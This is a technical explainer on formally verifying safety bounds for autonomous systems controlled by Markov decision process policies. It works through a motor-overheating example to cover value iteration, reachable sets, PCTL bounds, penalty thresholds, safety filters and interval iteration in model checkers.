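# Formal verification of safety bounds for autonomous systems controlled by Markov decision process policies

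## Markov decision processes, policies and safe bounds

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. An autonomous system, such as a mobile robot or a unit that warns pilots of a collision, chooses its own actions, but their outcomes depend partly on chance. Engineers often model such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the situations the system can be in, the actions it can take and the probability of each outcome. A computer then calculates a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in every situation, and the system follows it in operation. Because the whole policy exists before the system runs, engineers can try to prove beforehand that it never leads to danger, or does so only with some small probability.

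Operations researchers developed MDPs in the 1950s, and most users since then have wanted good policies rather than proofs about them. The proofs come from model checking, a branch of computer science in which a program automatically and exhaustively checks a model of a system against a formal requirement. Probabilistic model checking extends this method to models that involve chance, using tools such as PRISM and Storm. In *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska and Parker name exhaustiveness as a key strength over simulation, which samples only some of the runs a model allows. Papers on verification often call a policy a "strategy", a "scheduler" or an "adversary".

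### The model and a small example

An MDP is a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions, not all of which need be available in every state. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the system takes action a in state s, and for each state and available action these probabilities sum to 1. R(s, a) is the numerical reward for taking a in s. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward one step from now is worth γ times the same reward now.

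"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. In such a model, a motor that has been hot for an hour behaves exactly like one that just became hot, unless the modeller splits "hot" into several states.

Papers on verification usually define an MDP with a different tuple. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) include an initial state and a labelling function, which attaches names such as "hazard" or "goal" to states, and they add rewards separately when a requirement needs them. This suits safety analysis because one can use the labels and probabilities to check whether a system can enter a hazard state, without knowing the reward.

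As an example, a robot's motor can be cool, warm, hot or overheated, and at each step the robot either works or rests. Working earns a reward of 1 and raises the temperature by one level with probability 0.2 from cool or warm, but only 0.01 from hot. Resting earns 0 and lowers the temperature by one level, except that a cool motor stays cool. The overheated state is unsafe, and the robot cannot leave it.

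| State now | Action | Next: cool | Next: warm | Next: hot | Next: overheated | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cool | work | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cool | rest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| warm | work | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| warm | rest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hot | work | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| hot | rest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| overheated | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | value fixed at −C |

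The overheated state is an absorbing state. *Decision Processes*, a section of an online textbook, defines this as a state in which no action has any effect and no further reward arrives. The overheated state has a single value, −C, where C is a penalty that the designer picks. The discount factor is 0.9.

We compare two policies. "Always work" selects the work action in every state except overheated. "Rest when hot" selects work when the motor is cool or warm and rest when it is hot.

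### Values and the Bellman equation

Policies are usually ranked by their expected discounted total reward, which is the reward now, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after, and so on, averaged over all possible outcomes. Discounting keeps this total finite. With γ = 0.9, a motor that could work for ever without risk and earn a reward of 1 at each step would have a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Discounting also gives little weight to the distant future, so a reward or penalty 50 steps ahead counts for only about half a per cent of its undiscounted value.

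Write V(s) for the highest expected total that any policy can achieve from state s. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) }

The sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the best available combination of reward now and discounted value afterwards. For the hot motor the equation becomes

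V(hot) = max { 1 + 0.9 · [0.99 · V(hot) − 0.01 · C], 0.9 · V(warm) }

where the left entry belongs to working and the right entry to resting. Which of them is larger depends on C.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so value iteration finds the values by repeated approximation. It starts with a guess, for instance 0 for every state except the overheated one, whose value stays at −C. It puts the guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as a better guess, and repeats. After one sweep the cool state has value 1, because working earns 1 and the guessed value of the next state is 0. The warm state also has value 1. After two sweeps the cool state has value 1 + 0.9 · (0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 1) = 1.9. The University of Washington's *MDP solutions* (2019) does the same arithmetic for a robot car that can be cool, warm or overheated; with no discounting, driving fast from cool is worth 2 after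 one sweep and 3.5 after two.

Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most 0.9, so less than 0.003 per cent of the original error is left after 100 sweeps. The program then builds a policy by choosing the action that attains the maximum in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total possible in the model.

A program has to stop iterating at some point, which leaves its values slightly wrong. This matters less for safety than it might seem, because the system runs the policy, which is a definite list of actions that a verifier can analyse whether or not it is optimal.

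### From decision process to Markov chain

An MDP leaves the choice of action in each state open, and a policy π fixes it. In state s the system takes action π(s) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, π(s)). The result is a Markov chain, which has one row of transition probabilities for each state and no decisions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice per state. The chain produced by π is the closed-loop system that a safety proof is about.

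The motor's two policies choose the same action when it is cool or warm, so their chains share those rows of the table and differ only in the row for hot. Under "always work", a hot motor stays hot with probability 0.99 and overheats with probability 0.01. Under "rest when hot", it becomes warm with probability 1.

Policies with memory need a more careful construction. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues treat the general case by making every history of the system a separate state of the chain, which gives infinitely many states. If the policy remembers only which of finitely many modes it is in, they reduce the chain to a finite one whose states record the mode, the last action and the current state of the MDP. Deadlines are a common reason for memory. Kwiatkowska and Parker point out that the policy with the best chance of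 reaching a target within a fixed number of steps may have to act differently depending on how many steps are left. For the discounted total in a finite MDP, some optimal policy always depends only on the current state, so the motor's chains need only four states.

The chain determines the reachable set, which contains every state that the closed-loop system can enter from given starting states. A search finds this set by beginning with the starting states and repeatedly adding every state that has a non-zero probability of coming next, until there are no new states to add. Under "always work", a motor that starts cool can become warm, then hot, then overheated, so all four states are reachable. Under "rest when hot", the search adds warm and hot and then stops, because a hot motor can only go back to warm.

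This search depends only on whether each probability is zero. If the chance of overheating from the hot state were one in a billion instead of one in a hundred, the "always work" policy would have the same reachable set.

An invariant set is a set of states that the closed-loop system never leaves once inside. Under "rest when hot", {cool, warm, hot} is invariant. The motor starts in this set, and the set does not contain the overheated state, so the policy is safe. Under "always work", the only invariant set that contains cool is the full set of four states. The overheated state on its own is also invariant under any policy, so an invariant set can be unsafe. The reachable set is the smallest invariant set that contains the starting states, but a proof can use a larger one if that is easier to find or describe.

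An end component is a related notion that applies to the MDP before a policy is chosen. Forejt and colleagues define it as a part of the MDP, possibly with some actions removed, in which the system can stay forever and can get from any state to any other. The motor has one that consists of cool, warm and hot, with every action allowed except working when hot. Some policy can therefore keep the motor within these three states, but the installed policy may not do so. For example, "always work" does not.

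### Hard and probabilistic bounds

A hard bound is a proof that no unsafe state is reachable in the model. Such a proof exists for the policy "rest when hot" but not for "always work".

Many systems cannot meet a hard bound, because under every useful policy some sequence of chance events leads to an accident. A probabilistic bound is a proof that the probability of reaching an unsafe state, within a stated time or ever, is at most a stated number. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the example of an airbag whose probability of failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds must be at most one in a million.

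Verifiers write such requirements in a formal language so that a program can check them. A common choice is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which combines statements about what happens over time with limits on how probable it is. For the motor, one might require

P≤0.01 [ F≤100 overheated ]

This formula means that the motor has at most a 0.01 probability of overheating within the first 100 steps. The F stands for "eventually", the 100 attached to it is the deadline in steps, and the 0.01 attached to the P is the limit on the probability. Without the deadline, the formula would limit the probability that the motor ever overheats, which is a far stronger requirement for a machine that runs for years. The operator G stands for "always", so G ¬overheated describes a run in which the motor never overheats.

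A hard bound can be written in the same notation, as P≤0 [ F overheated ]. In a finite chain, the probability of ever overheating is zero exactly when no path leads to the overheated state, because any such path would have a finite number of steps, each with a positive probability, so its probability would be positive.

These formulas contain neither the reward nor the penalty C. The value of "always work" from the cool state combines the reward for work and the discounted penalty for overheating into one number, which can be high despite a considerable risk of overheating if the reward is large enough. The probability of overheating has to be computed from the chain.

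As Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) write in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". If a real motor can go straight from warm to overheated, the proof for "rest when hot" still holds for the table above, but the motor can still burn out.

### Computing a policy, verifying it, and verifying all policies

Three tasks have similar names. Computing a policy means searching the MDP for one that does well by some objective. Verifying a given policy means building the Markov chain it induces and checking whether that chain meets the requirement. Verifying the worst case means checking that the requirement holds under every policy, including those nobody would use in practice.

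The confusion is understandable because "verification" without further qualification usually means the worst case over all policies in the literature on MDPs, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues define it that way. Kwiatkowska and Parker also note that verification in this sense and the search for a policy have essentially the same solution method, since both compute the highest or lowest probability that any policy can produce. Replacing "max" with "min" in the same program gives the answer to a very different question.

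*Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) states that an MDP satisfies a PCTL upper bound on a probability exactly when the maximum probability over all policies is within the bound. For the motor, P≤0 [ F overheated ] is false on the MDP because "always work" is among the policies. The same formula is true on the chain for "rest when hot". Both results are correct, but only the check on the chain is about the controller in the robot. The minimum probability over all policies can make an unsafe controller look safe. It is zero here, which proves that a safe policy exists, but a designer who had installed "always work" would still have an unsafe controller.

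Volk and colleagues use a children's game to show how much the probability under one policy can differ from the maximum over all policies. The players throw a die and try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. They have a real decision only when the die shows a basket, which lets them take any fruit they like. Volk and colleagues first use Storm to compute the policy with the highest probability of winning. They then fix that policy, build its Markov chain, and compute the probability that the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives, which is 0.7726. The maximum probability of the same event over all policies in the MDP is 0.9120, because a policy chosen only for picking the cherries can do better at that than one chosen for winning the game. If picking all the cherries were a safety requirement, reporting 0.9120 for the winning policy would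 overstate its probability of meeting the requirement by 0.14.

A policy can be safe by construction if the search for it used the safety requirement as its objective. A solver that maximises expected discounted reward compares policies by their total reward, which reflects the risk of overheating only through the penalty. Its policy therefore still needs a separate safety check.

The worst case over all policies is still the right thing to compute when the designer does not control some of the open choices. Forejt and colleagues list unknown environment behaviour, the order in which parallel components act, and parts of a design not yet specified as sources of such choices. Suppose that the robot follows "rest when hot" but a human operator may override the rest command. Fixing the robot's policy then no longer produces a Markov chain, because a hot motor may either rest or work, with no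 probability assigned to either. The proof has to cover both possibilities, and the hard bound no longer holds.

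## How an optimal policy determines which states are reached

Overheating affects the motor's expected total reward only through the penalty C, so the optimal policy runs the motor when it is hot whenever the reward gained exceeds the expected discounted penalty. The overheated state is then reachable. The reachable set therefore depends on the penalty, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. For the motor, a few lines of algebra show where this set changes.

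### The optimal policy of the motor

Start with "rest when hot" at a discount factor of 0.9. A hot motor earns nothing now and is warm at the next step, so V(hot) = 0.9 · V(warm). A warm motor earns 1 and then stays warm or becomes hot:

V(warm) = 1 + 0.9 · [0.8 · V(warm) + 0.2 · V(hot)]

Putting the expression for V(hot) into this equation gives V(warm) = 1 + 0.882 · V(warm), so V(warm) = 1/0.118 ≈ 8.4746 and V(hot) ≈ 7.6271. The equation for the cool state then gives V(cool) ≈ 9.0194. None of these values depends on C, because the motor never overheats under this policy.

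A policy is optimal if no single change of action, in any state, improves on these values. Resting a cool or warm motor is worth at most 0.9 · 9.0194 ≈ 8.12, which is less than working it. That leaves the hot state, where working once and then returning to the policy is worth

1 + 0.9 · [0.99 · 7.6271 − 0.01 · C] ≈ 7.7958 − 0.009 · C

Resting is worth 7.6271. It is the better choice when 0.009 · C > 0.1687, that is, when C exceeds about 18.7.

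With C = 10, the optimal policy always works. Its value in the hot state solves V(hot) = 1 + 0.9 · [0.99 · V(hot) − 0.1], which gives 8.35, while resting would give 8.04. Under this policy, the motor eventually overheats with probability 1, after an average of 110 steps: 5 to become warm, 5 more to become hot and 100 to overheat. The penalty is ten times the reward for a step of work, but it usually comes so late that the expected discounted penalty from the hot state is only 0.83. With C = 20, the optimal policy rests when the motor is hot, so the overheated state is unreachable.

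The same calculation for a general discount factor γ gives V(hot) = γ / [(1 − γ)(1 + 0.2γ)] under "rest when hot". Resting is optimal when C is above [1 − (1 − 0.99γ) · V(hot)] / (0.01γ).

| Discount factor | V(hot) under "rest when hot" | Penalty above which resting is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 108.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.45 | 35.3 |
| 0.9 | 7.63 | 18.7 |
| 0.95 | 15.97 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 82.64 | none needed |

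With a discount factor of 0.99, working the hot motor is worth 81.99 − 0.0099 · C, so resting is better even with C = 0. An overheated motor earns no further reward, and the lost future work is a large enough penalty by itself. A designer might lower the discount factor to make value iteration converge faster and thereby make an unsafe state reachable.

If the discount factor stays at 0.9 and a hot motor overheats with probability q when it works, resting is optimal when the penalty C is above roughly 0.264/q − 7.63. For q = 0.05, no penalty is needed. For q = 0.001 the threshold is 256, and for q = one in a million it is about 264,000. A rarer accident therefore requires a larger penalty to keep it out of the reachable set. The size of a non-zero probability affects which policy the solver picks, even though it does not affect which states a fixed policy can reach.

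### Penalties large enough to guarantee safety

The obvious remedy is a very large penalty for failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows when such a penalty guarantees safety and when it is only a rule of thumb. The theorem applies to deterministic systems and uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. It requires that rewards be bounded and that, from any state outside the kernel, the system fail within a fixed number of steps T, whatever the controller does.

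Under these conditions a finite threshold exists. For any penalty above it, every optimal controller that starts in the kernel avoids failure and also earns as much as the best safe controller. Raising the penalty further does no harm. In discrete time a sufficient threshold is

p* = [ R_U · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

R_U is the largest reward available outside the kernel. R_out is the largest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_in is the smallest reward for any action that does. V_min is the best safe controller's lowest value in the kernel.

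p* grows so quickly because of the division by γ^T. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_min is 0 and γ is 0.9, a penalty of about 23 is enough when failure follows within 10 steps. When failure can take 50 steps, the formula gives about 2,150. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalize the earlier one.

A simulated satellite shows how the reward affects the penalty for failure needed to make the optimal controller safe. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If the only reward is for reaching the target orbit at rest, any positive penalty is enough. If the reward is for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, even though the reward is only 1 per step. This reward makes it attractive to enter states near the right height in which the satellite is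 moving too fast to avoid failure. A reward function that also subtracts for speed and thrust requires a penalty of 136.

The motor is random, so the theorem does not cover it, but a short argument leads to a similar conclusion for a finite MDP. From a given starting state, a policy's value is G − C · ρ, where G is its expected discounted reward and ρ is the expected discount factor at the moment of failure. ρ is positive if the policy can fail and 0 if it never does. A safe policy therefore beats an unsafe one once C exceeds the difference in G divided by the unsafe policy's ρ. There are finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so some finite C is large enough for the safe policy to beat every unsafe one of this kind. For "always work" from the hot state, G is 9.174 and ρ is 0.0826, while the safe policy's G is 7.627, so the threshold is (9.174 − 7.627)/0.0826, which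 is again 18.7.

However, ρ can be tiny, and the designer rarely knows it before solving the problem. Very large penalties also cause numerical trouble and can hinder exploration when a system learns its policy by trial and error. If every policy has some chance of failing, no penalty produces a hard bound, and Massiani and colleagues expect that penalties would then make controllers worse at their task.

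### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP represents the risk of failure as a cost separate from the reward. The solver finds a policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a stated limit.

If the limit is above zero, the best policy may have to choose its actions at random, which no penalty can reliably reproduce. Massiani and colleagues demonstrate this with two actions, one that keeps the system safe and earns nothing, and one that earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01, so the best permitted policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1. If a penalty p replaces the limit and θ is the probability of the risky action, the expected total is 0.1 · θ · (1 − 0.1 · p). The best θ is 1 when p is below 10 and 0 when p is above 10. At p = 10, the ideal penalty, all values of θ are equally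 good, so a solver could return any of these policies, including the one that always fails.

Whether the cost is discounted also matters. Many formulations discount it like the reward. For a motor that starts cool and always works, the expected discounted cost of one overheating is 0.034. This policy satisfies a limit of 0.05 even though the motor is certain to overheat eventually. If the cost is 1 on entering the overheated state and is not discounted, its expected total equals the probability of ever overheating, so the limit bounds that probability directly.

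### Maximizing the probability of staying safe

*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) replaces the task reward with a reward of 1 for each step in a safe state and 0 for each step in an unsafe one, and maximizes the long-run average without discounting. It makes every unsafe state absorbing, so a run that fails receives 0 at every later step and has a long-run average of 0, while a run that never fails has an average of 1. The expected average is therefore the probability of never failing, and its maximum g(s) is the highest such probability that any policy can achieve from state s. The states with g(s) ≥ α are exactly those from which some policy can keep the system safe forever with probability at least α.

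A linear program finds g. It has a second unknown h(s) for each state, which accounts for rewards before the system settles into its long-run behaviour. The program minimizes a weighted sum of the g(s), with all weights positive, subject to two conditions for every state and action:

g(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) ≥ r(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′)

Here r(s) is 1 in a safe state and 0 otherwise. Omidi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that introduces a discount factor to make the computation converge. The factor affects the size of the resulting safe set, even though it is chosen for convenience.

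For the motor, the policies "rest when hot" and "never work" both have an average of 1, while "always work" has an average of 0. The calculation identifies the states that some policy can keep safe, but the designer still needs a way to choose a useful policy among the safe ones.

### Removing unsafe actions before optimizing

One can compute the safe region first and then optimize the reward inside it. The algorithm starts with all states that are not unsafe. It deletes every state in which every available action has some chance of leaving the set, and repeats this until no more states can be deleted. It then removes, from each remaining state, the actions that could lead outside the set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls the remaining states the maximal controlled-invariant safe set, which is the largest set of safe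 states in which some policy can keep the system forever.

For the motor, the set is {cool, warm, hot} and the only action removed is working when hot. If a hot motor had no rest action, the first round would remove the hot state. Working when warm would then also be removed, because it can make the motor hot.

Any policy for the reduced MDP keeps the system safe, and an optimal one achieves the highest reward possible for a safe policy. "Rest when hot" is now optimal for every penalty and every discount factor below 1. Like the search for reachable states, the procedure depends only on which transitions are possible, so a missing transition can invalidate the result, but an error in a non-zero probability cannot. Researchers have proposed using safe regions in ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system.

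If the set is empty or does not contain the starting state, no policy meets a hard bound, and the designer has to settle for a probabilistic one. Even when the set is large, enforcing safety may reduce the reward. At C = 10, the value from the cool state falls from 9.32 to 9.02.

### Safety filters

A safety filter makes a similar check while the system runs. This helps when the policy came from learning, or when nobody can solve the whole problem again with the unsafe actions removed. At each step:

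1. The policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. The filter determines which states could follow.
3. If all of them lie in the safe set, the system executes the action.
4. If not, the filter substitutes an action that keeps the system in the set.

The filter can substitute a safe action in several ways. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so the policy takes its best remaining option. Replacement executes an action from a backup policy, such as braking or resting. Projection, which suits numerical actions, executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. If the robot could set its workload anywhere between 0 and 1, and a hot motor could overheat only above 0.3, projection would reduce a proposed load of 1 to 0.3, while replacement might rest the motor completely.

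Filters also differ in how they test an action. Some simulate the system a short time ahead to check whether it can still recover. Others use a control barrier function, a formula whose value shows how close the system is to the edge of a known safe set, and limit how fast the system approaches that edge. A third group uses a safe set computed beforehand. All of them need the current state, so a filter that is correct in theory can still fail if perception is faulty.

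A safety filter can reduce performance if the policy was optimized without taking the filter into account. For example, suppose a robot's fastest route crosses a bridge that the filter will not let it enter. The policy chooses the bridge at every step, the filter stops the robot each time, and the robot never takes the longer safe route.

Oh and colleagues prove that this loss can be avoided by training the policy with the filter in place. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the algorithm learns from the consequences of the action actually executed. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if the next state is certain to lie in the maximal controlled-invariant safe set, which must be non-empty and closed. Every training episode must start in that set. The transition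 probabilities, rewards and filter must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded.

The system then never leaves the safe set, even during training. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place. The filter allows all safe actions and blocks all unsafe ones, so the filtered system can do exactly what a safe policy can do. A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment is therefore within ε of the best safe policy when it runs behind the same filter.

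A perfect filter loses nothing here compared with the best safe policy, but it does not recover the 0.3 that the motor loses at C = 10. It also requires finding the largest safe set, which is hard for a continuous system with many variables. A filter built on a smaller set can still be safe, but it blocks some harmless actions that the best policy may need. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues report no violations during training and final performance equal to or better than that of unfiltered learning.

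### A filter with a risk budget

When some risk is unavoidable, a filter has to set how much to allow at each step. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train two policies for this purpose in *RECREG*: a task policy that maximizes reward and a backup policy that minimizes the probability of ever violating the safety requirement. The backup policy's objective has no discount before the violation, so a late failure counts as much as an early one. The requirement can depend on past events. In one test, a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and the state includes its progress toward meeting this rule.

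The designer sets a total risk ε and divides it into budgets ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, one per step. At each step the filter computes the probability of ever failing if the system takes the proposed action and follows the backup policy from then on. If this probability is below that step's budget, the system executes the action. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action.

Suppose the motor has a total risk budget of 0.05 for 100 steps. An even split allows 0.0005 per step, so the filter never lets the motor work while hot, which carries a risk of 0.01. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a less cautious rule, which subtracts only the immediate risk of each executed action and adjusts the remaining budget for the system's survival so far. The motor may then work five times while hot, at a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049. The overheated state is now reachable, so this filter provides a probabilistic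 bound rather than a hard one.

Their theorem bounds the total probability of failure by ε if the budgets sum to at most ε and the backup policy, run alone from the start, fails with probability below ε. These conditions are slightly too weak. Suppose ε = 0.1 and there are two steps with budgets of 0.05 each. At the first step every action fails with probability 0.09, so the filter rejects the task policy's proposal, but the backup policy's action is just as risky. At the second step the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.04, and the filter allows it, although the backup policy has an action with no risk. The total probability of failure is 0.09 + 0.91 · 0.04 ≈ 0.126, which exceeds ε. The guarantee holds if ε is at least the sum of the budgets plus the backup policy's probability of failure from the start. This correction is small when the backup policy has almost no risk.

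RECREG has three modes. The exact mode is given the transition probabilities, the model-based mode estimates them from experience, and the model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly. The table shows the probability of meeting the requirement in three small simulated environments, and includes ordinary Q-learning, which has no filter, for comparison. The figures for the learned modes and Q-learning are averages over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs.

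| Environment | Required | Q-learning | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 0.96 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| BridgeCrossing | 0.95 | 0.368 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| MiniPacman | 0.99 | 0.396 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.894 |

The exact mode's 0.951 has a reported error of ± 0.009, so it is compatible with the target of 0.96. The 0.894 in MiniPacman clearly misses the target. The model-based mode came close to the target there, but its return was only 0.063, against 0.912 for the model-free mode. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute most of the misses to larger state spaces, where estimation and exploration are harder. The learned modes need enough experience to estimate the risks accurately, so a finite training run can miss the target without contradicting the theory.

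Another version, for camera images, uses the learning system DreamerV3. On one robot navigation task, it cut the violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005, while the return fell from 22.2 to 17.3. This version allows a risk of 0.01 at every step of a 1,000-step episode. These risks sum to 10, so the theorem gives no bound, and the improvement is only an experimental result.

### Ties and near-optimal policies

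At the motor's exact threshold, C ≈ 18.74, "always work" and "rest when hot" are both optimal. The motor is certain to overheat eventually under "always work" but never overheats under "rest when hot". Which policy is installed depends on how the program breaks ties, perhaps by taking whichever action is listed first.

Some methods must handle ties explicitly. Massiani and colleagues call a value function safe only if all of its optimal controllers are safe, and their threshold ensures a strict gap between staying in the kernel and leaving it. RECREG's task policy learns a value of 0 for every rejected action. When the safe actions in some state are also worth 0, the proof only holds if the policy breaks the tie by choosing a safe action.

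A strict gap is a safeguard only if the policy is exactly optimal. At C = 20, the unique optimal policy rests when hot and has a value of 9.02 from the cool state. "Always work" has a value of 8.98, so a solver with a tolerance of 1 per cent could return it. Stopping value iteration early can also produce a policy that works the hot motor. If the program starts from 0 in every state except the overheated one, the policy still does so after 19 sweeps but rests after 20. A proof that the optimal policy is safe would not cover the table produced after 19 sweeps, so the verifier has to check the actions stored in the controller, together with the filter if there is one.

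## Computing a safety bound on a finite model

The verifier builds the Markov chain from the actions the system executes, including any that a filter substitutes. If the filter keeps a risk budget, each state of the chain must include the remaining budget. Checking a hard bound requires only a graph search, while checking a probabilistic bound also requires arithmetic on the transition probabilities.

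### Graph search for a hard bound

The search for the reachable set works on a graph with an arrow from each state to every state that can come next. It follows each arrow at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows.

The search can also run backwards. It starts with the set of unsafe states, repeatedly adds every state that has an arrow into the set, and records how many steps each one is from an unsafe state. Under "always work", the hot state is 1 step from overheating, the warm state 2 and the cool state 3. An engineer can follow the decreasing distances to find and inspect a shortest route to an accident. Under "rest when hot", the search ends at once because no other state has an arrow into the overheated state. If the search ends without assigning a distance to a starting state, that state has a hard bound.

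If some choices are open, the graph needs the arrows of every permitted action.

### Failure within a time limit

Let x_k(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s. With no steps left, x_0(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Unsafe states keep the value 1, and every other state gets its next value from the previous ones:

x_k(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · x_{k−1}(s′)

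For "always work", this gives the following probabilities of overheating:

| Steps allowed | From cool | From warm | From hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.0199 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.00558 | 0.0297 |
| 4 | 0.001436 | 0.0104 | 0.0394 |
| 100 | 0.594 | 0.615 | 0.634 |

The entry 0.0004 is the probability of the only three-step route, 0.2 · 0.2 · 0.01. The model fails the earlier requirement, a probability of at most 0.01 within 100 steps, by a wide margin. It would meet the same limit for a deadline of 7 steps, where the probability is 0.0092, but not for 8, where it is 0.0134. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that computing the probability for a deadline of k steps takes exactly k sweeps through the states, so no convergence test is needed.

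### Failure at any time

Without a deadline, the probability x(s) of ever reaching an unsafe state satisfies a system of linear equations. Unsafe states have x(s) = 1, and for all others

x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · x(s′)

Under "always work", the equation for the hot motor is x(hot) = 0.99 · x(hot) + 0.01, so x(hot) = 1. The other two equations then give x(warm) = 1 and x(cool) = 1.

Under "rest when hot", the same equations only require the cool, warm and hot states to have equal values. Any shared value from 0 to 1 solves them, and the true probability is the smallest solution, 0. The verifier therefore runs the backward search first and sets x(s) = 0 for every state with no route to danger, so that the remaining equations have exactly one solution.

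With a thermal cut-out, the motor's probability of eventually overheating is strictly between 0 and 1 under "always work". When this motor works while hot, it overheats with probability 0.01, switches itself off permanently and safely with probability 0.04, and stays hot with probability 0.95. If x(hot) is the probability that a hot motor eventually overheats, then x(hot) = 0.95 · x(hot) + 0.01, so x(hot) = 0.2. A cool or warm motor is certain to become hot eventually, so its probability of overheating is also 0.2.

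### Open choices

If an operator may override the robot's rest command, the verifier takes the worst permitted action in each state:

x(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′)

The same change to the step-by-step recursion gives a worst-case bound for a deadline. For the original motor, the worst operator overrides every time, which reproduces the "always work" probabilities of 0.594 within 100 steps and 1 eventually. If the operator may override only ten times in the motor's life, each state must also record the number of overrides used. The worst-case probability then falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096.

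### PRISM, Storm and the stopping problem

Programs such as PRISM and Storm automate these steps. The user describes the system in a modelling language, and the tool builds the states and transitions, searches the graph and computes the probabilities. *UMB* is a file format for exchanging these models between tools. *UMB* (2026) lists storing policies as a possible extension, so for now users who want to share an installed policy in this format must export the Markov chain it produces.

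A tool can solve the equations exactly, but many use value iteration because it usually scales better. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that it was then the default in both PRISM and Storm. Value iteration starts with 0 in every safe state and applies the recursion above once per sweep, so after k sweeps it has computed the probability of failure within k steps. To estimate the probability of ever failing, it has to stop after a finite number of sweeps.

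The usual rule is to stop when no value changes by more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, the calculation for "always work" stops after 241 sweeps and gives 0.902, but the correct answer is 1. Each further sweep would add less than 0.001, but it would take hundreds more to get close to 1. If a hot motor overheated with probability one in a million per step, the program would stop after one sweep and give a risk of 0 for the cool motor, even though that motor is certain to overheat eventually. Because the values rise from 0, stopping early always understates the risk, apart from rounding errors.

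This problem does not arise for the discounted values used to compute the policy, because the discount factor limits how much error can remain. A probability of failure has no discount factor. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tested three model checkers on a 41-state MDP for which the correct answer is 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, MRMC returned 0, and IscasMC also failed. They built on an example by Haddad and Monmege, who had identified the problem. In a similar chain, each step forward succeeds with probability one half, and a failure sends the system back to the start. Progress towards the end is so slow that the usual stopping rule ends the computation far too soon. Baier and colleagues also found inaccurate results in standard benchmarks, not just artificial examples.

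### Interval iteration and end components

*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. In every safe state, the lower bound starts at 0 and rises, while the upper bound starts at 1 and falls. The true probability always lies between them, so the program can stop when the gap is smaller than the tolerance.

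For "always work", the upper values stay at 1, which is correct. The lower value for the cool state passes 0.999 after 698 sweeps, nearly three times as many as the naive rule allowed. The program then reports an interval from 0.999 to 1.

Haddad and Monmege also bound the number of sweeps in advance. Let η be the smallest non-zero transition probability, and let I be a number of steps within which the system can reach a final outcome from any state under any policy. After n · I sweeps, the gap is at most (1 − η^I)^n. This bound proves that the method terminates, but it is a poor estimate of the running time. For "always work", where η is 0.01 and I is 3, it guarantees a gap below 0.001 only after about 20.7 million sweeps.

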